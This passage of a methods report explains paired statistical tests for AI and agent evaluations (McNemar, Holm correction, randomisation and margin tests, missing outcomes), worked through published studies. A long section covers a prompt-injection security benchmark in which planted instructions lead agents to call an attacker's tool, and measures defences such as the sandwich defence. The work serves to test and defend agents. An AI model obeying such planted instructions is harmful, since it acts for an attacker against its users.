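The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, although nothing guarantees this. With exactly eight discordant pairs, the test rejects at 7 to 1, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance 7% of the time. The test is stricter for other numbers of discordant pairs, which keeps the overall rate below 5%. An *unconditional* exact test, which also uses the number of concordant tasks, performs about as well but is much harder to calculate.

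Mid-p is therefore a sensible default, and *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer it in small to moderate samples. The exact test suits decisions that need a strict limit on the rate of false alarms. The choice can determine whether a result counts as significant. In a medical study of 21 children that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, seven changed in one direction and one in the other, which gives p = 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p. In the 100-task example at the start of this report, with ten breaks and four fixes, the evidence is weak under every version of the test, with p = 0.18 for the exact test, 0.12 for mid-p and 0.11 for chi-square.

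A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of 27 prompt conditions on 164 programming problems, pairs the chi-square test with an *odds ratio*, the ratio of the two discordant counts. In the 20-task example it is 8/1 = 8. To interpret it, take a task with success probability p₀ at baseline and p₁ under the perturbation, with independent runs:

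probability of a fix / probability of a break = p₁(1 − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p₁)]

If the perturbation multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor for every task, the ratio of fixes to breaks estimates that factor. Nine discordant pairs give a very rough estimate, with an exact 95% interval from 1.07 to 355. The odds ratio also ignores the concordant tasks. Eight fixes and one break give a ratio of 8 whether the benchmark has 20 tasks, for a gain of 35 percentage points, or 2,000 tasks, for a gain of 0.35 points, so evaluators should report the paired difference as well.

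### Whether one run per condition is enough

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* applied the exact test to five agents that fix software bugs. The perturbation was a helpful addition to the bug report, a diagnosis of the failure that a program produced by comparing passing and failing test runs. With each of two models, every agent attempted 300 bugs both with and without the diagnosis. In the weakest of the ten comparisons, 31 bugs were fixed only with the diagnosis and 6 only without it (p = 0.00004). The paper warns that the test does not measure how much results vary between reruns, because it "treats each outcome as fixed".

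This could suggest that the p-value is invalid when the agent is random, but it isn't. For any task:

probability of a fix = p₁ − probability of passing both times

probability of a break = p₀ − probability of passing both times

If the perturbation leaves the task's success probability unchanged, p₁ equals p₀ and a discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, although a task with a success probability of 0.5 produces discordant pairs more often than one with a probability of 0.95. Rerun variation produces the discordant pairs in this case, so the test already allows for it.

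The argument requires tasks to be independent, and a hidden setting can make them dependent. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied a benchmark of 400 attacks on agents. Sorting the tool list instead of reverse-sorting it raised the attackers' success rate by up to 19 points for some agents, because the benchmark's naming convention put the attackers' tools first in the sorted list. If the baseline used one order and the perturbed condition the other, many tasks would shift together and the p-value would be misleading.

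The warning is right about two other limits of a single run, one of which is low power. In the earlier example of a rise in success probability from 0.2 to 0.3, one run per condition on 100 tasks gives about 24 fixes and 14 breaks, and the chi-square test detects the effect only about 37% of the time. With ten runs per condition, the standard error from run noise would fall from 6.1 points to 1.9, and an evaluator would almost never miss the ten-point effect. Bounite and Iklassov planted a three-point effect in their data, and for the agent whose results depended most on hidden settings, McNemar tests on single runs detected it in only 29.5% of 2,000 replicates.

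A single run also can't show which tasks changed. A task that passes half the time in both conditions will appear to change in half of all experiments. The repair-agent researchers inspected all 48 cases where the agent succeeded only without the diagnosis, to find out how the diagnosis had caused the failure. In 15 the agent with the diagnosis had fixed only part of the problem, and in 13 it had produced no patch. But some of these failed attempts might have succeeded on another try. With Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same agent with the same diagnosis had different outcomes on 12 to 29 bugs, or about 6 to 15 in each direction. The agents lost 1 to 10 bugs each in the main comparison, so rerun variation could account for all the losses with that model.

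To check whether the overall gains would persist, the researchers repeated both conditions twice with the open model Qwen3.5, and the condition with the diagnosis once with Haiku. They then compared every run that had the diagnosis with every baseline run of the same agent. All 55 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests, and the smallest gain was 23 bugs. The comparisons are not independent because they share runs, but they show that the Qwen3.5 result did not depend on one lucky run. The Haiku comparisons all still rely on a single baseline run.

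### Effects that cancel on average

The fair-coin argument assumes the *sharp null*, which is that no task's success probability changed. The weaker *average null* requires only that the average success probability stayed the same, so it still holds if a perturbation helps on half the tasks and hurts equally on the rest.

On a fixed benchmark, the McNemar test is too strict under the average null. The chi-square version estimates the variance of fixes minus breaks by the number of discordant pairs. The true variance is the number of tasks times the mean rerun disagreement rate. By the flip-rate identity, that rate equals the expected flip rate minus the mean squared effect. The test therefore overestimates the variance whenever the perturbation affects individual tasks.

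For example, suppose the success probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7 on half the tasks and falls from 0.7 to 0.3 on the others. The expected flip rate is 58%, but mean rerun disagreement is only 42%. With many tasks, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 2% of the time. In the extreme case, a deterministic agent gains exactly as many tasks as it loses, so fixes minus breaks is zero on every repetition and the test never rejects.

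In task-population inference, by contrast, the choice of tasks is random too. Under the average null, a newly drawn task is as likely to be a fix as a break, so each discordant pair is again a fair coin toss, even if the effects on individual tasks are large. This also holds for a deterministic agent, whose outcomes are fixed once the evaluator has chosen the tasks. The sharp null would be of little use for such an agent, since a single flip disproves it.

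A significant McNemar result therefore supports a claim about the average pass rate if the tasks are independent and there are enough discordant pairs. A non-significant result does not rule out large effects that cancel, as in the simulated clinical cases.

### Detecting a degraded model

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted McNemar's test to check whether a more efficient way of running a model has made it less accurate. One common method is quantisation, which stores or processes the model's numbers with fewer bits. Kübler and colleagues define the *degradation probability* as the chance that a discordant pair is a break. This probability is above one half exactly when the model has become less accurate.

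Kübler and colleagues therefore use a one-sided exact test. Its p-value is the probability of seeing at least the observed number of breaks if a fair coin decided whether each changed outcome was a break. When there is an excess of breaks, this is half the two-sided p-value. The extra sensitivity is legitimate only if the evaluator decided before seeing the results to look only for losses. They treat the randomness of a run as part of the random draw of a task, so their test concerns the average null for a population of tasks.

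They tested 17 altered versions of several models on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Some of the results, with questions from all benchmarks pooled, were:

| Model and change | Accuracy loss (points) | Flip rate | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain rerun | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different GPU type | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit format (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
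| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.000001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

The McNemar test was not significant for either the rerun or the change of GPU, although both flipped hundreds of answers. The two 8-bit versions of the small model have almost the same flip rate, but only one lost accuracy. That version's flip rate and accuracy loss imply roughly 1,240 breaks and 1,040 fixes. Detecting this slight imbalance took more than 2,000 discordant pairs.

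Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways. The *pooled* test adds up the fixes and breaks from all benchmarks, which works best when the loss is spread across them. The *max drop* test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how strong the strongest evidence on any benchmark would be by chance, so it suits a loss confined to one benchmark. *Fisher's method* is based on the product of the benchmarks' p-values and is a compromise between the other two.

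They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. It also weakens their claim that the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points. The model with that loss had p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Multiplying the smallest by three, to allow for the choice between tests, gives 0.075, even without correcting for the other versions they tested. The evidence is much stronger for a loss of 0.61 points in another version of the 70B model, where all three p-values were below 0.001.

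They also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since concordant pairs take computing time but give no evidence about direction. To find such questions, they ran the original 8B model ten times at temperature 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. The outcome never changed on 5,604 of them. The reduced set kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. This saves a lot of computation when an engineer checks many small changes to the same model. Removing questions is riskier for an agent perturbation such as a faulty tool, which may break tasks that the agent otherwise always passes.

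### Holm correction for several tests

A study that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of the effects is real. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps that chance at or below 5% by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. The *Holm correction* gives the same protection and finds at least as many real effects. With m tests, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on down to 1 for the largest. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match.

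Holm's method works because the multipliers need to account for only the tests with no real effect. Suppose there are k of these. When the evaluator reaches the first of them in the sorted list, at least k tests remain, including that one, so its multiplier is at least k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these k tests to have a p-value below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

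Vaccarino and colleagues applied the correction to 12 comparisons. In their study, a language model translates a problem into a formal specification, and a solver then solves it. They compared their repair method with no repair and with a model that reviews its own work. Eight comparisons had corrected p-values below 0.0001. The other four, with uncorrected values recalculated from the counts, were:

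| Comparison | Fixes / breaks | Exact p | Multiplier | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint problems, Haiku 4.5, against self-review | 25 / 8 | 0.0046 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Constraint problems, Sonnet 4.6, against self-review | 23 / 9 | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 |
| Planning, Sonnet 4.6, against no repair | 6 / 0 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.063 |
| Planning, Haiku 4.5, against self-review | 53 / 35 | 0.069 | 1 | 0.069 |

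Two results that were significant before correction are no longer significant after the Holm correction. Bonferroni would have multiplied every p-value by 12, raising the one in the top row to 0.055, so that result would no longer have been significant either. In *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agent software that modifies itself, the largest of three p-values was 0.012. Holm left it unchanged, whereas Bonferroni would have tripled it.

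The six planning fixes for Sonnet come from three runs on the same 300 problems, so some problems may appear more than once. Vaccarino and colleagues do not count repeated runs as additional tasks, and they test each run separately. For another model, Qwen3-Coder, the gain on planning problems had a pooled p-value of 0.041 but was not significant in any of the three runs. They call this gain marginal, which is reasonable for a claim about planning problems in general. For a claim about the benchmark itself, requiring significance in every run is too strict because each run has low power. Under the sharp null, the discordant pairs from independent runs are independent and equally likely to favor either condition, so the evaluator can pool them.

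### Tests within seeds and intervals across seeds

Within each seed, Hu and colleagues analysed their voice and keyboard data with the mid-p McNemar test, Holm correction and a *bootstrap* interval, calculated by resampling the questions many times and recalculating the paired difference each time. Across seeds, they treated the five paired differences as five measurements and calculated a 95% interval from their mean and spread. For the casual spoken version, 21 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations showed a loss whose across-seed interval excluded zero, and one showed a gain whose interval did. If speech had no effect, only one or two of the 30 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

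The paper does not report the McNemar p-values, but simple arithmetic suggests where the two levels would differ. The Holm correction covers all combinations of alteration, benchmark and model, of which the main results contain 535. For any result in a single seed to be significant, the smallest p-value must therefore be below 0.05/535, or about 0.00009. If 20 of 200 questions flip, at least 19 must flip in the same direction, a net change of 9 points. If 40 flip, at least 33 must flip in the same direction, a change of 13 points. The compressed version, which lowered scores on GSM8K by 26 points, should easily meet this threshold. Casual speech lowered scores on the arithmetic benchmarks by only about 5 points, so most of its single-seed tests would probably not be significant.

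The across-seed intervals use five times as much data as each test within one seed and have no correction for multiple tests. If 15% of questions flip, the paired difference from one seed has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A typical interval from five seeds then extends about 3.4 points on either side of the mean, narrow enough to detect many losses of 5 points. The disagreement would therefore come from differences in power and strictness, so a non-significant test within one seed would not contradict the loss found across seeds.

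The benchmark also affects what the intervals measure. On most benchmarks, each seed draws different questions, so the spread across seeds includes some of the variation between tasks. But every seed on HumanEval uses the same 164 problems, so the spread there reflects only differences in the wording of the alterations and rerun noise. The largest loss from casual speech, 20.3 points for Qwen3-8B, was on HumanEval. The across-seed interval for that loss applies to those 164 problems and is probably too narrow for programming tasks in general.

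Some of the paper's smaller findings rely on a less cautious calculation. For example, the paper reports that hitting a neighbouring key lowers performance by 0.55 points less than typing a random letter, with p below 0.05. That test treats the 25 combinations of model and seed as independent measurements, but all five models answered the same questions within a seed, and each model contributed five of the 25 values. The true uncertainty could well be larger than the test assumes, so the difference may be due to chance.

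## Several runs per condition: randomisation tests on a security benchmark

Running both conditions several times reduces the error from run-to-run variation. It also lets the evaluator compare either whole runs or tasks averaged over runs. Bounite and Iklassov mainly compared whole runs when they measured how well three defences protect agents from attack. Most of their data come from the benchmark that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. In each of the 400 tasks Bounite and Iklassov used, the agent receives a user's request, two useful tools, an attacker's tool and a planted instruction to use the attacker's tool. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool. In the formulas below, a successful attack takes the place of a pass, and the score is the *attack success rate*, which a defence should lower.

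### Randomness in a benchmark that repeats exactly

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models at temperature 0, with the server handling one request at a time. When they repeated a run exactly, all 400 outcomes stayed the same, so rerun disagreement seemed to be zero. But the benchmark's code stores the tool names in a Python *set*, a collection with no guaranteed order. The order depends on a number computed from each name, called its hash. According to LWN, these hashes depend on a seed that Python sets when it starts. Unless the evaluator fixes that seed, the agent may see the tools in a different order each time the benchmark starts.

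| Agent | Seeds tried | Outcomes that differ between two seeds (average) | Largest difference | Range of attack success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 14.2% | 17.0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 6.0% | 7.0% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 4 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.5 |
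| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.5 |

The attack success rate hides most of these changes because they go in both directions. Two runs of Gemma-3-27B had the same rate, 8.2%, but differed on 7% of the tasks. Tool order seems to explain all the differences. The outcome never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to give a task the same tool order. When the orders differed, the outcome changed in 1,313 of 15,331 comparisons.

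Sorting the tools would fix their order, but the result would then depend on the sorting rule. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reversed one. Bounite and Iklassov instead draw a random number, the *key*, for each full run and use it to shuffle the tools separately for each task. The order is still random, but the evaluator controls the draw and can average over several keys. With the key fixed, changing Python's seed no longer changed any outcome for any of the seven agents. Averaged over twelve keys, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 38.1%.

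### The variance of an average over K runs

As shown earlier, run noise gives the score of one full run on N independent tasks a variance of D/(2N), where D is the share of tasks on which two runs disagree. Here the two runs use independently drawn tool orders. Averaging over K independent runs divides the variance by K:

**variance of the averaged rate = D / (2NK)**

For Llama-3.1-8B, runs with two different keys give different outcomes on 13.6% of the 400 tasks. The attack success rate therefore has a standard error of √(0.136/800), or 1.3 points, for one run and about 0.5 points for an average over eight runs. For a difference between two conditions with K runs each on N tasks, the variances add to (D₀ + D₁)/(2NK), where D₀ and D₁ are the shares of tasks in each condition whose outcomes differ between two keys.

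Independence between tasks fails when all of them share one seed. The variance of a single run's rate then has a second term:

variance of one run's rate ≈ D/(2N) + average covariance between two tasks

Python's seed determines the tool order for every task at once. The benchmark has ten scenarios, such as financial analysis and medical advice, and the 40 tasks in each scenario share two useful tools. A seed that places both tools early in the list probably pushes the attacker's tool to the end in many of the 40 tasks, so their outcomes shift together.

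Across the seven agents, the variance between seeds averaged 1.7 times the prediction for independent tasks. In simulations with independent tasks, a ratio this high occurred 1.6% of the time. With a separate random order for each task, the ratio was 0.9 across the three agents that ran under twelve keys. For Llama-3.1-8B, the disagreement rate was about the same between seeds (14.2%) as between keys (13.6%), but the standard deviation of the attack success rate was 2.1 points with shared seeds and 1.2 with separate orders. These figures come from only five seeds and twelve keys.

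The dependence can be too weak to notice in any pair of tasks. Each task can covary with 399 others, so an average correlation of about 0.002 raises the variance by 70% and makes the standard error 1.3 times what a formula for independent tasks would give. A McNemar test has the same problem if the two conditions run under different shared seeds. In one of the study's simulations with no real effect, it gave false positives in 22% of replicates for Llama-3.1-8B. That figure depends on very few runs, though, because only 3 of the 52 seed pairs across all agents differed significantly.

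### Relabelling full runs

A *randomisation test* can allow for this dependence by keeping each full run intact. Suppose an evaluator runs an undefended agent six times and a defended one six times, with a new key for every run. If the defence changes nothing, all twelve runs come from the same process, and any six could equally well have been labelled "defended". The evaluator calculates the difference in mean attack success rate for each of the 924 ways to choose six runs out of twelve. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

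The smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or 0.002, which occurs when all six runs of one condition score higher than all six of the other. With four runs per condition, there are only 70 ways to divide the runs, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.029. Bounite and Iklassov began with four and found that no result could be significant after a Holm correction for six comparisons, so they extended every comparison to six runs per condition.

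The null hypothesis is the sharp null, that the defence affects no task. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) traces this reasoning to Ronald Fisher, and *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) notes that the test is exact for this null whatever statistic the researcher chooses. Under the average null, effects on individual tasks could average to zero but still change how much the total varies between runs. The runs would then no longer be interchangeable, and the test would be only approximate. The error is usually small when both conditions have the same number of runs.

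Relabelling requires the evaluator to carry out all the runs in the same way, but the tasks need not be independent. If the server changes after the undefended runs, the labels are no longer arbitrary. Alternating the two conditions protects against this and also makes the test usable with ordinary sampling noise on a commercial service, where every run is a new random draw even if the tool order stays fixed.

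### Matched runs and the sandwich defence

One of the benchmark's defences, the *sandwich defence*, repeats the user's request after every tool result. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one Python seed and by 1.8 points under another. Two undefended runs of the same agent could differ by up to 5 points, so neither reduction is strong evidence that the defence works.

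With six keys for the defended runs and six different keys for the undefended ones, the estimated reduction was 3.2 points, and the relabelling test gave p = 0.013 after correction. The draw of keys made this estimate too low, because the undefended agent's attack success rate was 1.6 points higher under the keys assigned to the defended runs than under the other six.

*Matched runs* avoid such differences by using the same keys in both conditions, so each task has the same tool order with and without the defence. For each of the K keys, the evaluator subtracts the undefended rate from the defended rate, then totals these differences under all 2^K ways of flipping their signs. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

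Bounite and Iklassov tested the sandwich defence with eight new keys, after fixing the design and analysis in advance. The differences for Llama-3.1-8B were −4.0, −4.5, −5.5, −4.8, −4.8, −5.5, −6.0 and −3.5 points, with a mean of −4.8. Only two of the 256 sign patterns give a mean this extreme, the observed one and its mirror image, so p = 2/256 = 0.008. The Holm correction for testing two agents doubles this to 0.016. A t interval from the eight differences runs from about −5.5 to −4.1 points. It is an interval for the average effect on these 400 tasks over random tool orders, for this agent and server.

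The null hypothesis is that the differences are independent and symmetric about zero. This is weaker than the sharp null, which states that the defence changes no outcome. The sharp null would be trivial here because, on a deterministic server, it implies a difference of exactly zero under every key. Any added text may change a few outcomes by accident, and the matched test checks whether those changes favour one direction.

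Matching removed about three quarters of the variance. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with the 1.7 expected between independent runs if both conditions vary as much as the undefended one. The earlier argument against relying on shared sampling seeds doesn't apply to keys, because a key fixes the position of each tool in both runs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) recommends sharing sampling seeds to compare models, but *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, found a gain only when outcomes under the same seed were positively correlated.

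The two designs gave different results for Qwen3.5-9B. With different keys in the two conditions, the sandwich defence appeared to raise the attack success rate by 1.2 points (corrected p = 0.013). With matched keys the increase was 0.4 points (p = 0.25), and with eight new matched keys it was 0.3 points (p = 0.125). More than half of the original estimate came from a chance difference between the two sets of keys. All the agents used the same keys, so an unlucky draw could affect several comparisons at once.

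### The worst-case margin

Randomisation tests assume that chance determined the settings of each run. The author of a defence could instead try several tool orders and report the most favorable one. Bounite and Iklassov's *margin test* guards against this with a simple bound. Each outcome that changes moves the attack success rate by 1/N, so a change of setting cannot move the rate by more than the share of outcomes that it changes. The difference between two conditions cannot move by more than the sum of the two shares:

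margin = share of outcomes that change at baseline + share that change under the perturbation

The evaluator runs both conditions under two settings and attributes an effect to the defence only if the difference exceeds the margin under both. This procedure uses no null hypothesis or p-value. The evaluator concludes that another setting could reverse the effect only if it changed more outcomes than switching between the two settings did.

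In the sandwich comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 undefended outcomes and 44 of the defended ones. The margin is therefore 103/400, or 25.8 points, far above the measured reductions of 4.5 and 1.8 points. The test attributed the change in attack success rate to the defence in five of the 18 combinations of defence and agent examined. In one of these, a warning placed around the user's request lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points, against a margin of 6.2. With Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points, but the margin was 21.0, even though the undefended rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds.

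The bound is so strict because it counts every changed outcome as moving against the effect. A deliberate choice of order can nearly produce this, as when sorting replaced reverse sorting for Llama-3.1-8B and 84 of the 93 changed outcomes went the same way. The bound is much too pessimistic for random variation. Adding tasks reduces the standard error because gains and losses cancel, but it doesn't systematically reduce the margin.

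More runs per condition reduce the margin. The averaged version splits each condition's runs into two halves, calculates each task's success frequency in each half, and uses the average absolute change in frequency in place of the share of changed outcomes. For undefended Llama-3.1-8B runs in both conditions, the margin fell from 27.1 points with two runs per condition to 17.6 with six. The guarantee is also incomplete, because a pair of seeds may miss outcomes that another seed would change. The share of tasks that changed across all the seeds was 1.5 to 2.3 times the average for two.

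### Planted effects and cost

To compare the methods' power, Bounite and Iklassov planted effects of known size. In each replicate, they randomly split an undefended agent's twelve runs into two groups of six, then chose a random set of tasks and marked the attacks on them as failures in every run of one group. The table gives the share of 2,000 replicates in which each method detected the effect.

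| Agent | Planted effect (points) | Relabelling, six runs per condition | McNemar, one run per condition | Margin test, six runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 74.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| | 3 | 100% | 29.5% | 0% |
| | 5 | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2 | 100% | 24.4% | 0% |
| | 3 | 100% | 53.5% | 0% |
| | 5 | 100% | 98.3% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 100% | 39.4% | 0.2% |
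| | 3 | 100% | 74.9% | 14.0% |
| | 5 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The comparison favors relabelling partly because relabelling uses six times as many runs. By the variance formula, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B has a standard error of 1.8 points with one run per condition and 0.75 with six. A two-point effect is therefore 1.1 standard errors with one run and 2.7 with six, which explains most of the gap in power. A McNemar test that pooled the discordant pairs from six independent pairs of runs should do about as well here, since each task has its own random order. Unlike the pooled test, relabelling remains valid when tasks depend on each other.

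The detection rates are only illustrative, because all the replicates for an agent reuse the same twelve runs. The planted effects are also simpler than real ones, since they never make an attack succeed and affect the same tasks in every run.

One full run took 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours on the researchers' hardware. A single pair of runs therefore takes 1 to 5 GPU-hours, and a comparison with eight keys per condition, which needs 16 runs, takes 8 to 38. For small effects, the researchers suggest using at least eight keys, the same ones in both conditions. Eight is also the smallest number of matched pairs that can give a significant result after correction for six comparisons, because the smallest possible corrected p-value is then 6 × 2/2⁸ = 0.047.

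Bounite and Iklassov caution that most of their evidence comes from one benchmark and from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and that only three agents ran under twelve keys. They specified only the last sandwich test entirely in advance. Their comparisons hold within one *serving instance*, a single launch of the model server. On another benchmark, two instances with identical settings gave different outcomes on 116 of 397 tasks. When they used commercial services, exact repeats changed 13.8% of the outcomes for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, so they could not isolate the effect of Python's seed.

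### When tasks are the unit

All of these tests concern only the 400 tasks in the benchmark. To generalise to similar tasks, the evaluator needs a different randomisation. The evaluator averages each task's runs within each condition, takes the difference between the two averages, and randomly flips the signs of these differences across tasks. With one run per condition, this is the exact McNemar test, because every non-zero difference is +1 or −1 and each sign is flipped with probability one half.

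Lamberti (2026) used this method in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*. Seven models corrected 36 R scripts, with the reviewer's comments either in a plain list or attached to the relevant lines of code. Each model attempted every task 13 times per condition, which gave 468 pairs of runs per model. For one model's correctness, the intraclass correlation of the paired differences was 0.95. The *design effect*, the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the overall mean, is 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.95, or 12.4. The 468 pairs give about as much information about new tasks as 38 independent pairs would, only slightly more than the 36 tasks.

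Treating the pairs as independent would make false positives far too likely. *AgentRewind* (2026) makes the same point and averages repeated runs on 82 tasks before pairing them. Singh (2026) followed the same principle in *DreamBench-SWE*, which tests memory in coding agents on 60 tasks with three seeds each. The test swapped the condition labels for all three seeds of a task together, and the difference between 95 and 89 successes out of 180 gave p = 0.518.

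Suppose a perturbation reliably breaks three of 36 tasks, and every other task has the same outcome in every run. With six runs per condition, relabelling full runs gives p = 0.002, because every perturbed run scores lower than every baseline run. Flipping signs by task gives p = 2/2³ = 0.25, however many runs there are, because only three differences are nonzero. The perturbation lowered the score on this benchmark, but three affected tasks are weak evidence about its average effect on tasks outside the benchmark.

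If tasks come in families, the family may have to be the unit of analysis. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, flips the signs of whole families of related tasks. Its 14 families give 16,384 sign patterns, few enough to calculate the p-value exactly. Bounite and Iklassov applied the same idea to the effect of sorting the tools. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 7 only with the reversed list, and an exact McNemar test over tasks gave a corrected p-value of 0.0002. Flipping signs for the ten scenarios instead gave a p-value of 0.41. The increase in successful attacks is clear for these tasks if they vary independently, but the ten scenarios don't show that it would extend to new ones.

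An evaluator can also shuffle the condition labels within each task. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) did this for 43 tasks with three runs per condition and got p = 0.034. An exact McNemar test on majority votes, where six tasks favored one condition and none favored the other, gave p = 0.031. Like relabelling full runs, shuffling within tasks tests the sharp null on a fixed benchmark, but it requires the tasks to vary independently.

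| Procedure | Null hypothesis | Must tasks be independent? | Conclusion applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling full runs | The perturbation changes nothing | No | These tasks |
| Sign flips on matched runs | Differences between runs are independent and symmetric about zero | No | These tasks |
| Margin test | None (worst-case bound) | No | These tasks, under any setting that changes no more outcomes than the measured one |
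| Shuffling labels within tasks | The perturbation changes nothing | Yes | These tasks |
| Sign flips on per-task differences | Differences between tasks are independent and symmetric about zero | Yes, or flip whole families | Tasks like these |

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives a general framework for shuffling labels, which assumes exchangeable errors, and for flipping signs, which assumes symmetric errors.

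### Failed runs as missing outcomes

A run can also end without measuring the agent, for instance because the server rejects the request. Agent Security Bench has only two outcomes, so it counts such a run as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model's input format was incompatible with the benchmark's messages, and the server rejected all 400 requests. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score.

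Partial failures are harder to notice. A defence that puts markers around the user's request caused Mistral-Nemo-12B's server to reject 71 of 400 tasks in one run, compared with 4 without it. The benchmark's reported attack success rate was 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it. But on the 320 tasks that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

A third outcome, *inconclusive*, keeps these cases separate. An evaluator can report the share of inconclusive runs in each condition and compare the conditions on the tasks with a conclusive outcome in both. That comparison may be biased if the excluded tasks differ from the others. To bound the effect across all tasks, the evaluator can count every inconclusive run as a successful attack in one condition and as a failed attack in the other, and then do the reverse. For the defended run with 71 rejections,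 the effect could lie between −1.5 and +17 points, before allowing for run-to-run variation.

In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of handling failed runs. They gave more neutral names to the attackers' tools in the same benchmark and counted an attack as successful only if the agent never refused. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% of runs failed under the original names and 5.9% under the new ones. The neutral names raised the attack success rate by 13.2 points if failed runs were dropped, 12.0 if they all counted as unsuccessful attacks and 13.9 if they all counted as successful. These estimates don't cover the worst case, because each rule treats failed runs the same way under both sets of names. Counting them as successful under one set and unsuccessful under the other gives a range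 of about 8 to 18 points, so the neutral names still raise the success rate, but the size of the increase is less certain than it appears from the three estimates.

The rule for handling runs without a score hardly matters when such runs are rare. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written instructions help agents, counts them as failures. They make up 0.6% of runs without the instructions and 1.0% with them, so no other rule could change the 16.4-point gain in solved tasks by more than a point. In a study of command-line tasks, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded infrastructure failures, which accounted for roughly 27% of the original runs. With that many missing outcomes, a difference in failure rates between conditions could shift the result by more than most real effects would.

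Repeating the run is a better remedy for temporary faults. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) uses a clean account to repeat any run whose outcome the test setup determined. Repeating doesn't help if the perturbation itself makes the server reject the request, since the new attempt will fail for the same reason.

Evaluators also shouldn't discard the agent's own failures. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts invalid tool calls and exhausted budgets as agent failures and leaves only infrastructure failures unscored. *Benchmarks as Software* grades runs that reach the time limit on whatever the agent has done by then, and 11.8% of those runs pass. A run in which the agent answers without calling any tool is also a real outcome, but such runs can make a low attack success rate misleading. With the warning around the user's request, 76 of the 110 attacks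 that no longer succeeded against Mistral-Nemo-12B ended without a tool call. Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend reporting the attack success rate together with how often the agent acts.

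## Sparse transition cells: a robot-policy benchmark and a 60-task study

Splitting results by type of change, severity or stage of failure can leave only a few tasks in each cell. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report enough counts in *RoboCasa-Shift* to show which conclusions such small cells can support. They tested GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on four simulated kitchen chores, including washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. Each chore had 20 fixed starting situations, or *episodes*, and the 80 episodes count as the tasks here.

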